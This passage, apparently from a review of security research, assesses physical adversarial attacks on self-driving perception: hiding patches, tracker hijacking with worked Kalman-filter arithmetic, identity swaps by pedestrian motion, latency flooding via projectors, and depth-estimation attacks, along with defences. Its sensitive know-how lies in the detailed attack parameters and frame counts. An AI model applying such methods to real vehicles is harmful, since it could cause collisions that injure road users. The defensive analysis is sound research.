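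The YOLOv5 results also show that attacks with similar average success rates can lead to very different collision rates. Over all nine distance bands, the original shirt succeeded in 53% of frames and the redesigned one in 56%, but the redesigned shirt raised the collision rate at 30 mph from 10% to 80%. It did worse than the original beyond 35 m and much better between 15 and 25 m, the last stretch in which the car could still stop in time.

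These collision rates need more caution than the stop-sign results. Wang and colleagues pasted the pattern digitally onto videos of a pedestrian, so the tests did not include the folds and faded colours of a real printed shirt. They also give no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes. This missing comparison matters most for YOLOv2, whose 100% rates may be partly due to it detecting people too late even without the attack. Without YOLOv2, the average collision rate for the original shirt falls to 33%, while the average for the redesigned shirt stays at 82%.

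The simulated car also relied on its camera alone. Lidar can detect a pedestrian's body whatever is printed on the shirt, and Wang and colleagues suggest that checking the camera against lidar might make collisions harder to cause.

### Gentler braking

The original stop-sign attacks failed partly because the simulated car braked hard. Wang and colleagues repeated the FTE attack on YOLOv5 at 35 mph with three tracker settings and two braking rates. The original patch caused no violations with any tracker when the car braked at 6 m/s². When it braked at 3.4 m/s², the patch caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's settings (H = 4, R = 6), 50% with Autoware.AI's (H = 3, R = 5) and 40% with the long-memory tracker (H = 4, R = 40). SysAdv caused violations in 90% to 100% of runs across all these settings.

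The long-memory tracker did not clearly protect against the original patch, probably in part because the patch often kept the tracker from confirming the sign in the first place.

The patch may have contributed little to some of these violations. A car braking at 3.4 m/s² from 35 mph needs 36 m to stop, but YOLOv5 detected an unaltered sign in only 25% of frames from 35 to 40 m away and 52% from 30 to 35 m. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the car ran an unaltered sign at this deceleration. A planner that normally brakes gently but brakes harder when it detects a sign late could avoid many of these violations.

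### Tests since 2025

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), from a different laboratory, ran the closest re-test in *AdROD*. They placed a SysAdv patch on a stop sign in CARLA and drove a car with YOLOv5 towards it at 20 to 40 km/h (12 to 25 mph). The car followed a different rule from the one in the earlier tests, starting to stop once the detector had found the sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive.

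The car stopped safely for an unaltered sign at every speed. With the patch, its performance fell rapidly as speed increased. Matching the patch's brightness more closely to its surroundings weakens the attack, but at 40 km/h the car still missed more than half its stops at one partly matched setting and more than 10% with brightness fully matched. These results support the finding that faster cars are more vulnerable. In this test, the detector processed simulated images of the patch, whereas Wang and colleagues had dropped detections at random.

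Wu and colleagues' outdoor trial gives weaker evidence that the attack would cause a violation. As they drove towards a printed SysAdv sign, the patch had no effect between 20 and 12 m, then hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 m and in all frames between 8 and 4 m. A car travelling at 40 km/h needs about 10 m to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². At 20 frames a second, it would have had about 14 frames between 20 and 12 m in which to confirm the sign, so this printed patch would probably not have made it miss the stop.

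Wu and colleagues built their simulation to test a defence that generates up to ten randomly varied detectors for each frame, so that a patch optimised for one is unlikely to work against them all. When these detectors ran continuously, the car missed no stops at any tested speed. A version that needs less computation switches them on only after a tracked object suddenly disappears. With this version, the car occasionally missed a stop at 40 km/h because it had too few frames to start tracking the object, so the object's disappearance could not trigger the defence.

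In a CARLA case study, *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that stop signs altered with older patterns delayed automatic braking so much that the car drove past the sign. The detection rate for the unaltered sign was only 75%, so the car may have had little margin for error even without the attack.

Other recent system-level tests instead measure whether attacks make a car stop when there is no real stop sign. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reuses PASS and YOLOv3, but counts an attack as successful if the car stops for a fake sign. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) tests T-shirts that make a detector classify pedestrians as stop signs.

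No published closed-loop test of hiding attacks appears to use a detector newer than YOLOv5, which dates from 2020, so it is unclear whether the SysAdv violation rates apply to current detectors. The effect on real cars is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues optimised their patches with white-box access, which an attacker would rarely have to a commercial car, and list tests on systems such as Tesla's as future work. The later trial by Wang, Xie and colleagues used production cars, but it measured whether the sign appeared on the driver's display, not whether the car stopped.

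## How can a few false boxes send a tracked vehicle off course?

To hide an object that already has a track, an attacker has to make the detector miss it for many frames in a row, because the tracker keeps the track alive through shorter gaps. In the 2019 paper that contains the 98% claim, Jia and colleagues also proposed an attack that exploits this persistence, called tracker hijacking. The attacker gives the track a false sideways velocity, so the tracker moves the track away from the real object. On recorded video, this usually took only two or three frames.

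### Half a metre to the side

Suppose a self-driving car is following a car with an adversarial patch on its back. In one frame, the patch makes the detector replace the lead car's true box with a box of similar shape slightly to one side. The false box overlaps the predicted box enough for the tracker to match it to the lead car's existing track. The Kalman filter then shifts the track's position towards the false box. It also adjusts the velocity, because a box further left than predicted normally means the object is moving left faster than the filter estimated.

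When the attack stops and the true box returns, the track may have moved too far to match it. The track then continues sideways at the false velocity until the tracker deletes it after R consecutive misses. Meanwhile, the tracker treats the real car as a new object and reports it only after H consecutive detections.

The attacker wants the largest shift that the tracker will still accept. Jia and colleagues express this as finding the shift δ that satisfies

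maximise M(d + δ, τ)

subject to M(d + δ, τ) ≤ λ and IoU(d + δ, patch) > γ

Here d is the true box, τ is the track from the previous frame, and M is the matching cost, which rises as the box and the track overlap less. The first constraint keeps the cost within λ, the highest value at which the tracker accepts a match. The second requires the false box to overlap the patch by more than γ, because a patch generally affects the detector most strongly nearby. The algorithm moves the box step by step in the chosen direction and stops at the last position that meets both constraints.

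If a car is w metres wide and its box shifts sideways by s metres, the original and shifted boxes have an IoU of (w − s)/(w + s). For a car 1.8 m wide and a tracker that requires an IoU of at least 0.3, the box can shift by at most 0.97 m.

Take a smaller shift of 0.5 m, and assume that the filter's prediction was correct until then. Let the filter add 0.75 of the difference between the box and the prediction to the position, and 0.5 of it per frame to the velocity. These are the gains at which the filter equations in Jia and colleagues' appendix settle if the noise setting is 1 and time is counted in frames. The false box then moves the track by 0.375 m and gives it a false velocity of 0.25 m per frame, or 7.5 m/s at 30 frames a second. If no other box matches the track, its error after n more frames is

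error = (0.75 + 0.5 · n) · 0.5 m

That is 1.9 m after 6 frames and 15.4 m after 60.

The track drifts this far only if the attacker prevents the true box from matching it in the next few frames. One frame after the false box, the predicted box is 0.625 m off and has an IoU of 0.48 with the true box. If the detector finds the car in that frame, the tracker matches the detection to the old track. The correction reduces the position error to 0.16 m and leaves almost no false velocity, so the attack fails.

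The attacker therefore has to hide the true box for two more frames. By the third frame after the false box, the prediction is 1.1 m off, the IoU is 0.23, and the tracker rejects the match. Jia and colleagues point out that the patch has to create a displaced box only in the first attacked frame. In the other attacked frames it only has to hide the car, as in an ordinary hiding attack.

### False cut-ins and missing cars

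In a move-in attack, the patch is on a car parked at the roadside, and the attacker shifts the car's box towards the middle of the road. The tracker then reports a vehicle cutting in front of the self-driving car. With R = 60, this false track can last for 2 s. Jia and colleagues warn that if the self-driving car makes an emergency stop, a vehicle behind might hit it.

However, the false vehicle may not block the lane for the whole 2 s. At 7.5 m/s, a track 1.8 m wide completely crosses a 3.5 m lane in about 0.7 s. A slower track would stay in the lane longer but take more frames to separate from the parked car. With Apollo's R of 6, the tracker would delete the track after it had moved only 1.9 m, so the track would enter the lane only if the car was parked close to the lane.

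In a move-out attack, the patch is on the car ahead, and the attacker sends that car's track towards the side of the road. The real car is then missing from the tracker's list until the tracker confirms it again, which takes 200 ms with H = 6 at 30 frames a second. Jia and colleagues say the self-driving car may then crash into the car ahead, but they did not test this.

In 200 ms, a car travels 2.7 m at 30 mph and 6.3 m at 70 mph. If it had to brake at 6 m/s² with no distance to spare and braked 200 ms late, it would hit a stopped car at about 13 mph from 30 mph, or 19 mph from 70 mph. But a small safety margin is enough to avoid this. A car due to brake from 30 mph at a gentle 3.4 m/s² could make up for the delay by braking at 3.8 m/s² instead. If both cars are travelling at the same steady speed, a 200 ms delay hardly matters.

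The drifting track may also keep the self-driving car cautious for part of the gap. In the example above, the track remains partly in the car's path for the first five frames after the false box. But a planner that relied on forecasts might stop braking earlier, because the track appears to be leaving the lane quickly.

A single 200 ms gap is therefore dangerous mainly when the self-driving car is already close to its braking limit. An attacker might cause a much longer gap by repeating the hijack each time the tracker confirmed the tracked vehicle again, but neither Jia and colleagues nor the later studies of this attack report testing this.

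### Tests on recorded video

Jia and colleagues tested the attack on the same 20 Berkeley clips as plain hiding, ten for move-in and ten for move-out. They used the YOLOv3 detector and a tracker that matches boxes by IoU. On average, the attack needed two to three consecutive frames. With three frames, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with at most about 25% for plain hiding. The number of frames needed hardly depended on R and H, presumably because the attack separates the track from the car long before R misses would make the tracker delete it.

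The researchers used only recorded frames and did not print a patch, connect a planner or drive a vehicle. To count as successful, an attack again only had to stop the car's true box from matching a track, so the near-100% success rate does not measure how far the track moved or whether it entered or left the lane.

Later work suggests that the figure also depends on near-perfect control of the detector. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Jia and colleagues set the positions of the false boxes by hand in their evaluation instead of obtaining them from the detector. When Ma and colleagues rebuilt the patch-generation method from the earlier paper's appendix, it succeeded in only 20.7% of digital tests and in none of the physical tests. Qi Alfred Chen of the University of California, Irvine, co-wrote both papers, so a simple misreading of the first is less likely.

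The original test mostly shows that the tracker is vulnerable. An attacker who can place a box wherever they choose for one frame, then hide the car for one or two more, can separate the track from the car. Making a patch that controls the detector this precisely is harder.

### The filter's noise setting

How far one false box moves the track depends on the filter's setting for detector noise, called the measurement noise covariance, or cov. The higher the setting, the less each new box changes the track. Jia and colleagues tested values from 0.001 to 10 and say that systems in practice use 0.01 to 10.

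The table applies their filter equations to the 0.5 m example. The last column gives the number of frames the attacker must alter if the tracker requires an IoU of 0.3. This includes the frame with the false box and the later frames in which the attacker must hide the true box.

| cov | False velocity per frame | Error after 6 frames | Error after 60 frames | Attacked frames needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
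| 0.01 | 0.73 m | 4.9 m | 44 m | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 m | 3.4 m | 29 m | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 m | 1.9 m | 15 m | 3 |
| 10 | 0.11 m | 0.9 m | 6.7 m | 7 |

The filter in the study tracked pixels, so the distances in metres only illustrate the effect of the setting. A noise setting of 10 slows the attack but doesn't stop it. If the attacker uses the largest shift the tracker accepts, 0.97 m in this example, the attack takes three frames instead of seven. This fits the study's finding that three frames were nearly always enough across the usual range of settings.

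Attacks on a single frame succeeded in 50% of clips at a noise setting of 0.1 but only 30% at 0.01, although the lower setting should let one false box move the track further. The difference is only four of 20 clips, so it could be chance.

### Making a patch that moves the box

A detector such as YOLOv3 produces many candidate boxes, each with a confidence score, then keeps only the highest-scoring box in each group of overlapping candidates. To displace a car's box, a patch has to raise the score of a candidate to one side, lower the scores of the candidates around the true position, and give the new box the right size and place.

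These aims conflict during optimisation. The displaced candidate starts with such a low score that the gradient for raising it is weak. If the attacker combines the aims with fixed weights, the optimiser tends to adjust the position of a box that never appears in the output. If the weight on the scores is very high, a box appears but in the wrong place.

*WIP* (2023), a work-in-progress paper by Ma, Wang and colleagues for a vehicle-security workshop, proposed optimising the attack for one aim at a time. The optimiser changes only the scores until the displaced box survives the detector's selection, and then adjusts the box's position and size. The researchers tested the attack on ten Berkeley clips, altering two frames in each, and it succeeded in nine clips against YOLOv3 and eight against Apollo's camera detector. The two frames used different patches, which in practice would require a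 screen or a projector. The researchers left physical tests and defences to future work.

*ControlLoc*, a preprint by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), extended the method. It first searches the back of the car for the place where a patch most influences the detector, then designs the pattern. In a comparison with a fixed computing budget, this search raised the average success rate from 20% at random positions to 85%. The chosen place was often on the side opposite the direction in which the attacker wanted the box to move.

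ControlLoc also requires less knowledge of the tracker. The original algorithm used the tracker itself to find the best false box, but ControlLoc needs only the minimum IoU for a match, which the researchers say is similar across trackers. The attacker still needs white-box access to the detector.

In digital tests with four detectors, four trackers and clips from two driving datasets, the attack succeeded in 98.1% of cases and took 2.8 frames on average. Apollo's tracker was the most resistant, with the attack succeeding in 96.9% of cases. Against the same tracker, the older method succeeded in 24.8% of cases with three of the detectors and 8.3% with the fourth, YOLOX.

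### Outdoor tests with paper and with a screen

For the physical test, Ma and colleagues put a printed patch, 29 inches square, on the back of a sedan. They filmed the car inside a parking structure and on the structure's roof, then ran Apollo's detector and tracker on the recordings. They made 40 videos, five for each combination of place, attack goal and direction. The attack succeeded in 31 videos (77.5%), with a success rate of 85% on the bright roof and 70% in the darker interior. With no patch, the tracker followed the car normally in every case.

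In the version published in October 2025, Ma and colleagues write that static patches, including printed ones, are insufficient for this attack, and they use a monitor on the back of the car instead. This casts some doubt on the 77.5% they had earlier reported for a printed patch, and they don't explain the discrepancy in the introduction.

The argument against static patches makes sense. If a patch displaced the box by the same amount in every frame, the filter's estimate would soon settle at the displaced position, and the false velocity would fade. The attack needs a displaced box followed by a missing one. A printed patch might still produce this sequence by luck, for instance if its effect changed as the camera moved.

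A monitor can show a pattern that displaces the box, then another that hides the car. The researchers suggest inserting four or five such frames into an ordinary advertising video, which would make the attack hard to notice. The monitor attack succeeded 79% of the time on average across different backgrounds, angles and lighting conditions. The attacker still needs white-box access to the detector and the tracker's matching settings, and the researchers assume the attacker can film the chosen road in advance.

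An earlier physical attack, AttrackZone, used a projector. *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (2022) reports that it achieved its goals 92% of the time and took 0.3 to 3 seconds on average. But it targets Siamese trackers, which are neural networks that follow one selected object. Ma and colleagues say that they know of no self-driving system that uses such a tracker, and that the projector usually limits the attack to night-time.

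### Simulated stops and collisions

To measure the effect on driving, Ma and colleagues ran Baidu's complete Apollo software in the LGSVL simulator. They modelled the positions of hijacked tracks from the outdoor recordings and fed them into the driving software, rather than showing the simulated camera a patch. They counted unnecessary emergency stops in the move-in scenario, where a car was parked at the roadside, and collisions with the car ahead in the move-out scenario. The table shows the 2024 results, with 20 runs for each combination.

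| Attack | Source of the track positions | 20 km/h | 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move-in: emergency stop | Inside the structure | 100% | 90% |
| Move-in: emergency stop | On the roof | 95% | 80% |
| Move-out: collision | Inside the structure | 70% | 80% |
| Move-out: collision | On the roof | 60% | 75% |

Without an attack, there were no collisions or emergency stops. The preprint's headline figure of 81.3% is the average of all eight attack results, which combine emergency stops (91.3% on average) and collisions (71.3%). The preprint's text gives a collision rate of 65% at 40 km/h, but the values in its table average 77.5% at that speed and 65% at 20 km/h, so the speed in the text is probably wrong. In the 2025 version, the rates are 96.3% for stops and 72.5% for collisions.

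These rates probably apply only once a hijack has succeeded. The move-in attack worked in 70% of the videos from inside the structure, but the simulated car made an emergency stop in 90% to 100% of the runs based on those videos. If the two stages are independent, the chance that an outdoor attempt leads to a collision is closer to 75% × 71%, or about 53%. For an emergency stop, it is 80% × 91%, or about 73%. These estimates are rough because the researchers did not test the two stages together.

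The 71% collision rate is also surprisingly high for an attack that should make the car ahead disappear for only about 200 ms. At 20 km/h, a car travels 1.1 m in that time and needs about 2.6 m to stop when braking at 6 m/s². Such a short disappearance should cause a collision only if it happens at nearly the worst moment. The researchers may have chosen that moment, or the real car may have been missing for longer in the simulation. The 2024 preprint doesn't state how long the false track lasted or when the tracker reported the real car again, so it is hard to apply the collision rate to other cars.

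The emergency stops are easier to believe, because a planner should brake for a vehicle that seems to be cutting in, though how hard it should brake depends on how long the false vehicle stays in the lane. The researchers say the full effect on complete driving systems, especially commercial ones such as Tesla's, remains unclear.

### Possible countermeasures

The simplest defences alter each image before it reaches the detector. Ma and colleagues tried five in the 2024 preprint, including JPEG compression and added noise. Only median blur, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, gave partial protection. It needed a strong setting and also made the detector less accurate on ordinary images.

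Another option is to raise the tracker's noise setting, which reduces the effect of each false box but also delays the response to a vehicle that is actually cutting in. StrongSORT, one of the trackers in the study, adjusts this setting according to the detector's confidence in each box. Ma and colleagues suggest that this makes it more robust, but ControlLoc still succeeded against it in 97.5% of cases, possibly because the attack is designed to raise the detector's confidence in the false box.

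A tracker could also check whether an object's motion is physically possible. In the worked example, the track gains 7.5 m/s of sideways speed in one thirtieth of a second, an acceleration of 225 m/s², which no car can reach. If the tracker limited acceleration to 10 m/s², a track could gain only 0.33 m/s per frame, so the attacker would have to control the detector for many more frames. But correct boxes also jump around, particularly for distant cars, so a strict limit could make the tracker reject them.

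Ma and colleagues accept that fusion with other sensors might weaken the attack, but note that lidar adds cost and that attackers have fooled fused systems before. They did not test their attack on a fused system. An emergency brake that uses radar could prevent some move-out collisions even when the camera's tracker has lost the car ahead. It would not help against a move-in attack, because it can add braking but can't cancel a stop commanded by the planner.

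## Can attackers swap identities in a tracker or slow it down?

Attackers need control of the detector to move a track with displaced boxes, but they can swap identities even when every box is correct, because the tracker still has to decide which box belongs to which track. In simulation, a pedestrian who ran and stopped at the right moments swapped identities with another pedestrian in every trial against the tracker SORT. Other attackers slow the tracker down by filling it with false objects. Researchers have tested only some of these attacks with driving software. An identity swap caused one emergency stop in simulation, and delays caused crashes in most simulated runs. The evidence for attacks on appearance matching is limited to tracking results on recorded video.

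### How a tracker chooses between two people

In association, the step that pairs boxes with tracks, some trackers compare what objects look like as well as how far each box overlaps a track's predicted box. Suppose an attacker and a target have detected boxes a and b, and their tracks predict boxes A and B. If the distance d between two boxes is 1 − IoU, SORT's pairing is the one with the smallest total distance. It exchanges the two identities if

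d(a, B) + d(b, A) < d(a, A) + d(b, B)

The Kalman filter uses a constant-velocity model, so a person can make d(a, A) large just by changing speed. Suppose two people have bounding boxes 0.5 m wide, seen from the side at 10 frames a second. The attacker runs at 3 m/s towards a target walking ahead at 1 m/s, then stops abruptly 15 cm behind. Measured from where the attacker stopped, the filter predicts the attacker at 30 cm and the target at 25 cm in the next frame. If the detector finds the attacker at 0 cm and the target at 30 cm, the correct pairing has a total distance of 0.93 and the swapped pairing 0.67, so the tracker chooses the swapped pairing. Each track then follows the wrong person and can continue to do so.

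The swap depends on the 5 cm error in the target's position. If the target were exactly where the filter predicted, the correct pairing would win, with a total 1 − IoU of 0.75 against 0.85 for the swapped pairing. The correct pairing would win wherever the attacker stood, because 1 − IoU obeys the triangle inequality. Small errors are common, though, since a walker's box changes with every step.

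### Swapping identities by walking

*Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called ADVTRAJ that exploits this weakness. It uses no patch and changes no image, so defences that look for altered pixels don't apply. The attacker must know the camera's position and angle and be able to see the target.

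At each step, a computer calculates the attacker's next position by minimising the sum of two distances, one between the attacker's box and the target's predicted box, and the other between the two tracks' predictions for the following frame. The attacker may move at most 35 cm per frame, or 3.5 m/s. The computed paths suggested two manoeuvres that people can perform without a computer. In the first, an attacker who starts behind the target runs up and stops abruptly. In the second, an attacker who starts ahead waits for the target to pass and then suddenly speeds up in the same direction.

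The researchers planned the paths against SORT in CARLA and tested the same paths on five other trackers. They ran 100 random starts in each scene. They also performed the simpler manoeuvres in a car park, 40 times per scene, and filmed them from the bonnet of a Toyota Prius. The table gives success rates for pedestrians who looked alike and, in brackets, the rate of accidental identity errors in ordinary encounters.

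| Tracker | Simulated, crossing in front of a stopped car | Simulated, walking beside a moving car | Filmed, crossing | Filmed, walking beside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 100% (15%) | 100% (6%) | 37.5% (16%) | 30% (15%) |
| ByteTrack | 45% (16%) | 66% (5%) | 37.5% (16%) | 20% (10%) |
| OC-SORT | 69% (15%) | 69% (3%) | 35% (10%) | 40% (5%) |
| Deep OC-SORT | 74% (15%) | 80% (4%) | 30% (12%) | 45% (20%) |
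| BoT-SORT | 78% (12%) | 79% (10%) | 37.5% (10%) | 20% (5%) |
| StrongSORT | 77% (6%) | 85% (2%) | 0% (0%) | 15% (0%) |

The highest transfer rate was 93%, in a third scene with a fixed surveillance camera, while the highest from a car was 85%. The simulator also supplied exact boxes, even when one pedestrian blocked the view of the other. The filmed trials used a real detector, but their definition of success was easier to meet. Only one identity had to transfer, in either direction, whereas the simulation required both identities to swap and stay swapped.

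Different clothing helped the trackers that compare appearance. When one pedestrian wore black and the other white, BoT-SORT's rates in the two filmed car scenes fell to 17.5% and 0%, and StrongSORT made no errors. But appearance alone is unreliable. DeepSORT, which relies mainly on it, confused identities in 22.5% to 40% of ordinary encounters and 50% to 75% of attacks.

Cars can perform the manoeuvre too. In 15 attempts with two SUVs filmed from the roadside, it succeeded about 67% of the time against OC-SORT and never against StrongSORT.

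### Does a planner care who is who?

After a swap, the tracker still reports two pedestrians in the right places, so a planner that brakes for anything in its path would behave as before. The danger is that the car could mispredict where the pedestrians will go, because trajectory prediction uses each track's recent history.

Suppose two pedestrians are walking along the pavement, one a metre closer to the road than the other. If the tracker swaps their identities, one track jumps a metre towards the road. A predictor that averages speed over the last second would estimate that this pedestrian is moving towards the road at 1 m/s. If one pedestrian is directly behind the other, the jump is along the pavement and matters much less.

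Wang, Man and colleagues demonstrate an identity swap in a case study that connects Baidu's Apollo software to the CARLA simulator. Without an attack, the car drove past two pedestrians walking along the pavement. In the attack, one pedestrian (the attacker) came up behind the other (the target) and stopped, and the tracker gave the attacker's identity to the target. Apollo then joined the attacker's past path to the target's current position, forecast that the target would cross the road, and made an emergency stop.

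This shows that an identity swap can change driving, but one case can't establish a success rate. The opposite error could be more dangerous. A tracker might assign a pedestrian stepping into the road the history of someone walking alongside the road, which could delay the forecast of a crossing. The case study doesn't cover this error.

A tracker can also resist the swap but lose track of the attacker. In the surveillance trials, StrongSORT never transferred an identity, but it gave the attacker a new one in 60% of attempts, and BoT-SORT did so in 80%. A pedestrian with a new track has no history for the predictor to use and may briefly be missing from the tracker's list.

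### Attacks on appearance, tested on recorded video

Trackers that compare appearance use a neural network to turn each detected person into a list of numbers, the appearance features. FairMOT, for example, uses 512 numbers per person. It stores a running average for each track and combines two distances:

cost = λ · (distance in position) + (1 − λ) · (distance in appearance)

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers*, make a tracker swap two pedestrians' identities when their paths cross. They alter the pixels so that each person's appearance features match their own track less and the other person's more. If the two are too far apart for this to work, a second step shifts the detected centre of each person's box towards the other's track, one grid cell at a time. This second step also works against trackers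 that ignore appearance, such as ByteTrack.

The identity-swapping attack succeeded in more than 95% of cases and needed about four altered frames on average. In one example, altering two frames swapped two pedestrians' identities until the end of the video. Hiding a person for up to 20 frames hardly reached a 90% success rate. But the attacker must be able to edit the camera's images, and the researchers tested tracking on pedestrian videos without any driving software.

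BankTweak (2024) requires even deeper access. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as altering appearance features to control which object matches which track, and calls it impractical because the attacker has to inject noise inside the running software. An attacker with that much access to a car could probably interfere with its driving more directly.

Bouzidi and colleagues developed an attack called FADE for newer trackers, which replace the Kalman filter and the matching rule with a neural network. These trackers pass a learned vector for each object from one image to the next and can hold only a fixed number of vectors. FADE either fills this limited capacity with false objects or corrupts the stored vectors so that the network can no longer match objects to their existing tracks.

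The main measure is HOTA, a score from 0 to 100 that combines detection and identity accuracy. On crowded pedestrian videos, FADE's flooding attack lowered the MOTRv2 tracker's score from 59.6 to 29.6, while the hijacking attack by Jia and colleagues lowered it only to 58.3. Older attacks sometimes work against the new design, however. Daedalus, an older flooding attack, lowered the same score to 29.3, and on another tracker, MOTR, hijacking was about as damaging as FADE on less crowded videos.

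FADE's most worrying result for driving is how long a tracker can take to recover. In one example, a single altered image made a tracker drop every pedestrian, and it took 15 frames to start tracking them again. At 20 frames a second, a car at 30 mph would travel 10 m in that time. FADE also simulated sound waves that blur the camera image and electromagnetic interference that adds coloured stripes. These lowered HOTA by 5 to 19 points, but the tests did not include a planner.

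Single-object trackers have no identities to swap, so the AttrackZone attack instead targets the heatmap in which the tracker scores the object's possible positions. It projects light that shifts the tracker's box to a place the attacker chooses.

### Filling the tracker to slow it down

False objects slow a conventional tracker because it compares every new box with every stored track. Earlier latency attacks flooded only the detector, which usually limits the number of boxes it returns per image. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gets around this limit by exploiting the tracker's memory.

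SlowTrack divides the image into regions and creates false boxes in one region for H frames, long enough to start tracks. It then moves to the next region while the tracker keeps the first group as lost objects. Before those tracks reach R misses and are deleted, the false boxes return to the first region for one frame and reset the count. The number of tracks can therefore approach R times the detector's limit, or 3,000 tracks with a limit of 100 boxes and R = 30. A larger R, which protects a car against hiding attacks, makes this attack stronger.

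SlowTrack raised the processing time from about 0.021 to 1.08 seconds per image with YOLOv5 and SORT on one graphics card. Two attacks on the detector alone, Phantom Sponges and Overload, raised it to 0.20 and 0.41 seconds. SlowTrack's result probably depends on a longer R, because SORT's original setting deletes a track after one miss and would leave the attack little to exploit.

### From delay to distance

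At 30 mph, a car travels 14.5 m in 1.08 seconds, almost its whole braking distance at 6 m/s².

The effective delay can be even longer. If the software handles one image at a time, an object that appears just after the camera has taken a picture has to wait while the software processes that image and then the next one. That doubles the distance the car travels during the delay to 29 m. If the tracker also needs four detections before it reports an object, processing four images takes 4.3 seconds, in which the car travels 58 m.

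Ma and colleagues measured the delays on recorded video and fed a model of those delays into Apollo in the LGSVL simulator. They tested two scenarios, one in which another car changed lanes and one at a junction with a stop sign. The crash rates in the table are averages over four trackers, with ten runs for each tracker in each scenario.

| Attack | Lane change | Stop-sign junction |
|---|---|---|
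| None | 0% | 0% |
| Phantom Sponges | 17.5% | 22.5% |
| Overload | 40% | 42.5% |
| SlowTrack | 95% | 95% |

The paper's introduction gives a crash rate of 70% for SlowTrack, but the detailed results support 95%. A more serious problem is that longer delays did not always cause more crashes. Phantom Sponges delayed BoT-SORT by about 2.5 seconds and caused crashes in 40% to 50% of runs, while SlowTrack delayed ByteTrack by only 0.6 seconds and caused crashes in 80% to 90%. The delay measurements and crash tests may have used different videos, which could explain the mismatch, but it is still hard to say how much delay a car can tolerate.

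### Projected patterns

SlowTrack alters the whole camera image, including the sky, which nobody can do on a real road. The same group's later preprint, *SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), addresses this problem by using a $500 projector to cast patterns onto nearby surfaces. Each pattern covers the whole surface, because dividing a small surface into regions would leave room for few false boxes in each. Successive patterns produce boxes of different proportions, some tall and some wide, so that new boxes don't match existing tracks.

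In two car-park scenes, the projected patterns delayed processing by an average of 2.5 seconds across three trackers. When the researchers adapted the older attacks to the projector, SlowTrack's delay with SORT fell to about 0.1 seconds.

The driving tests used the delays measured with OC-SORT, the least affected tracker. The table averages the results at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed.

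| Projected attack | Delay with OC-SORT | Distance at 30 mph | Collisions, lane change | Stop-sign violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Sponges | 0.10 s | 1.3 m | 0% | 0% |
| SlowTrack | 0.19 s | 2.6 m | 0% | 7% |
| SlowPerception | 0.94 s | 12.5 m | 93% | 100% |

SlowTrack's 95% crash rate therefore does not apply to physical conditions. SlowPerception's rates are better supported because the delays come from filmed projections. The near-zero rates for the weaker attacks suggest that the cars could handle short delays.

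But the simulator received only the delay, not the false objects that caused it. Ma and colleagues point out that a car whose tracker outputs many false objects may stop before it crashes. They designed SlowPerception to keep most false tracks out of the tracker's output, but any that remained could still make a real planner brake.

The attacker also needs white-box access to the detector. Patterns made for YOLOv5 caused almost no delay with YOLOv3 or YOLOv4. Optimising the patterns against several detectors together helped only when the target detector was among them.

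One defence is to limit the number of tracks, which would limit the delay. But the tracker would have to protect the tracks of real objects, or false objects could take their places, as they do when FADE floods a tracker that has a fixed number of vectors. A car could also brake whenever its perception results arrive too late, which might prevent a collision but would let the attacker stop the car at will.

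## What happens to driving when the estimated distance is wrong?

A self-driving car can correctly detect and track the vehicle ahead and still hit it if it overestimates the distance. Researchers have caused such errors with printed patches and patterned car bodies, and some of the errors are large enough to cause a crash at 30 mph. But most of the researchers measured only the depth estimates or the 3D detector's output, so the effect on braking has been calculated more than tested.

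### Distance from a single image

Lidar and radar measure distance directly. Monocular depth estimation uses a neural network to estimate a distance for every pixel of one camera image. It needs only a cheap sensor. *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2022) reports that Tesla had built it into Autopilot and that Toyota and Huawei were investigating it.

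A single image does not determine distance. A car half as large at half the distance produces the same picture, so to recover the distance D, the network has to have learned how large cars usually are. Another cue is the point where the object touches the road. If the road is flat and the camera looks straight ahead from a height h, that point lies

y = f · h / D

pixels below the horizon, whatever the object's size. With a focal length f of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.5 m above the road, a car 15 m away touches the road 100 pixels below the horizon, and a car 22.5 m away 67 pixels below it.

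The network learns whatever features predict distance in its training data. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020) cites earlier work suggesting that networks rely on colour, vertical position and shadows, and argues that this makes them vulnerable. A printed pattern can change some of these features while the car stays where it is.

### Moving one object in the depth map

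Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, set out to move a chosen object to a chosen distance C without disturbing the rest of the scene. They looked for the altered image x′ that satisfies

minimise L(depth(x′), C · M + y · (1 − M)), with every pixel of x′ within ε of the original

Here y is the true depth map, M is a mask that equals 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and L measures the difference between two depth maps. The target is the true depth map with only the chosen object moved, farther away if C is large and closer if C is small.

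The researchers used C = 100 m on cars, pedestrians and riders in the KITTI driving dataset. Before the attacks, four networks estimated an average distance of about 21 m to these objects. White-box attacks that adjusted the image in many small steps raised the average estimates to between 56 and 80 m. In one image, the researchers could make a car at 11.4 m appear anywhere from 4.4 to 80.8 m away.

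These attacks were much less effective on other networks. An image optimised for one network usually lengthened another's distance estimates by only 10% to 30%, and by 70% at most. The attacker also has to edit the camera's images and prepare a separate change for each image. When Zhang and colleagues looked for one change that worked on every image, the error over the whole depth map only about doubled.

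### Printed patterns

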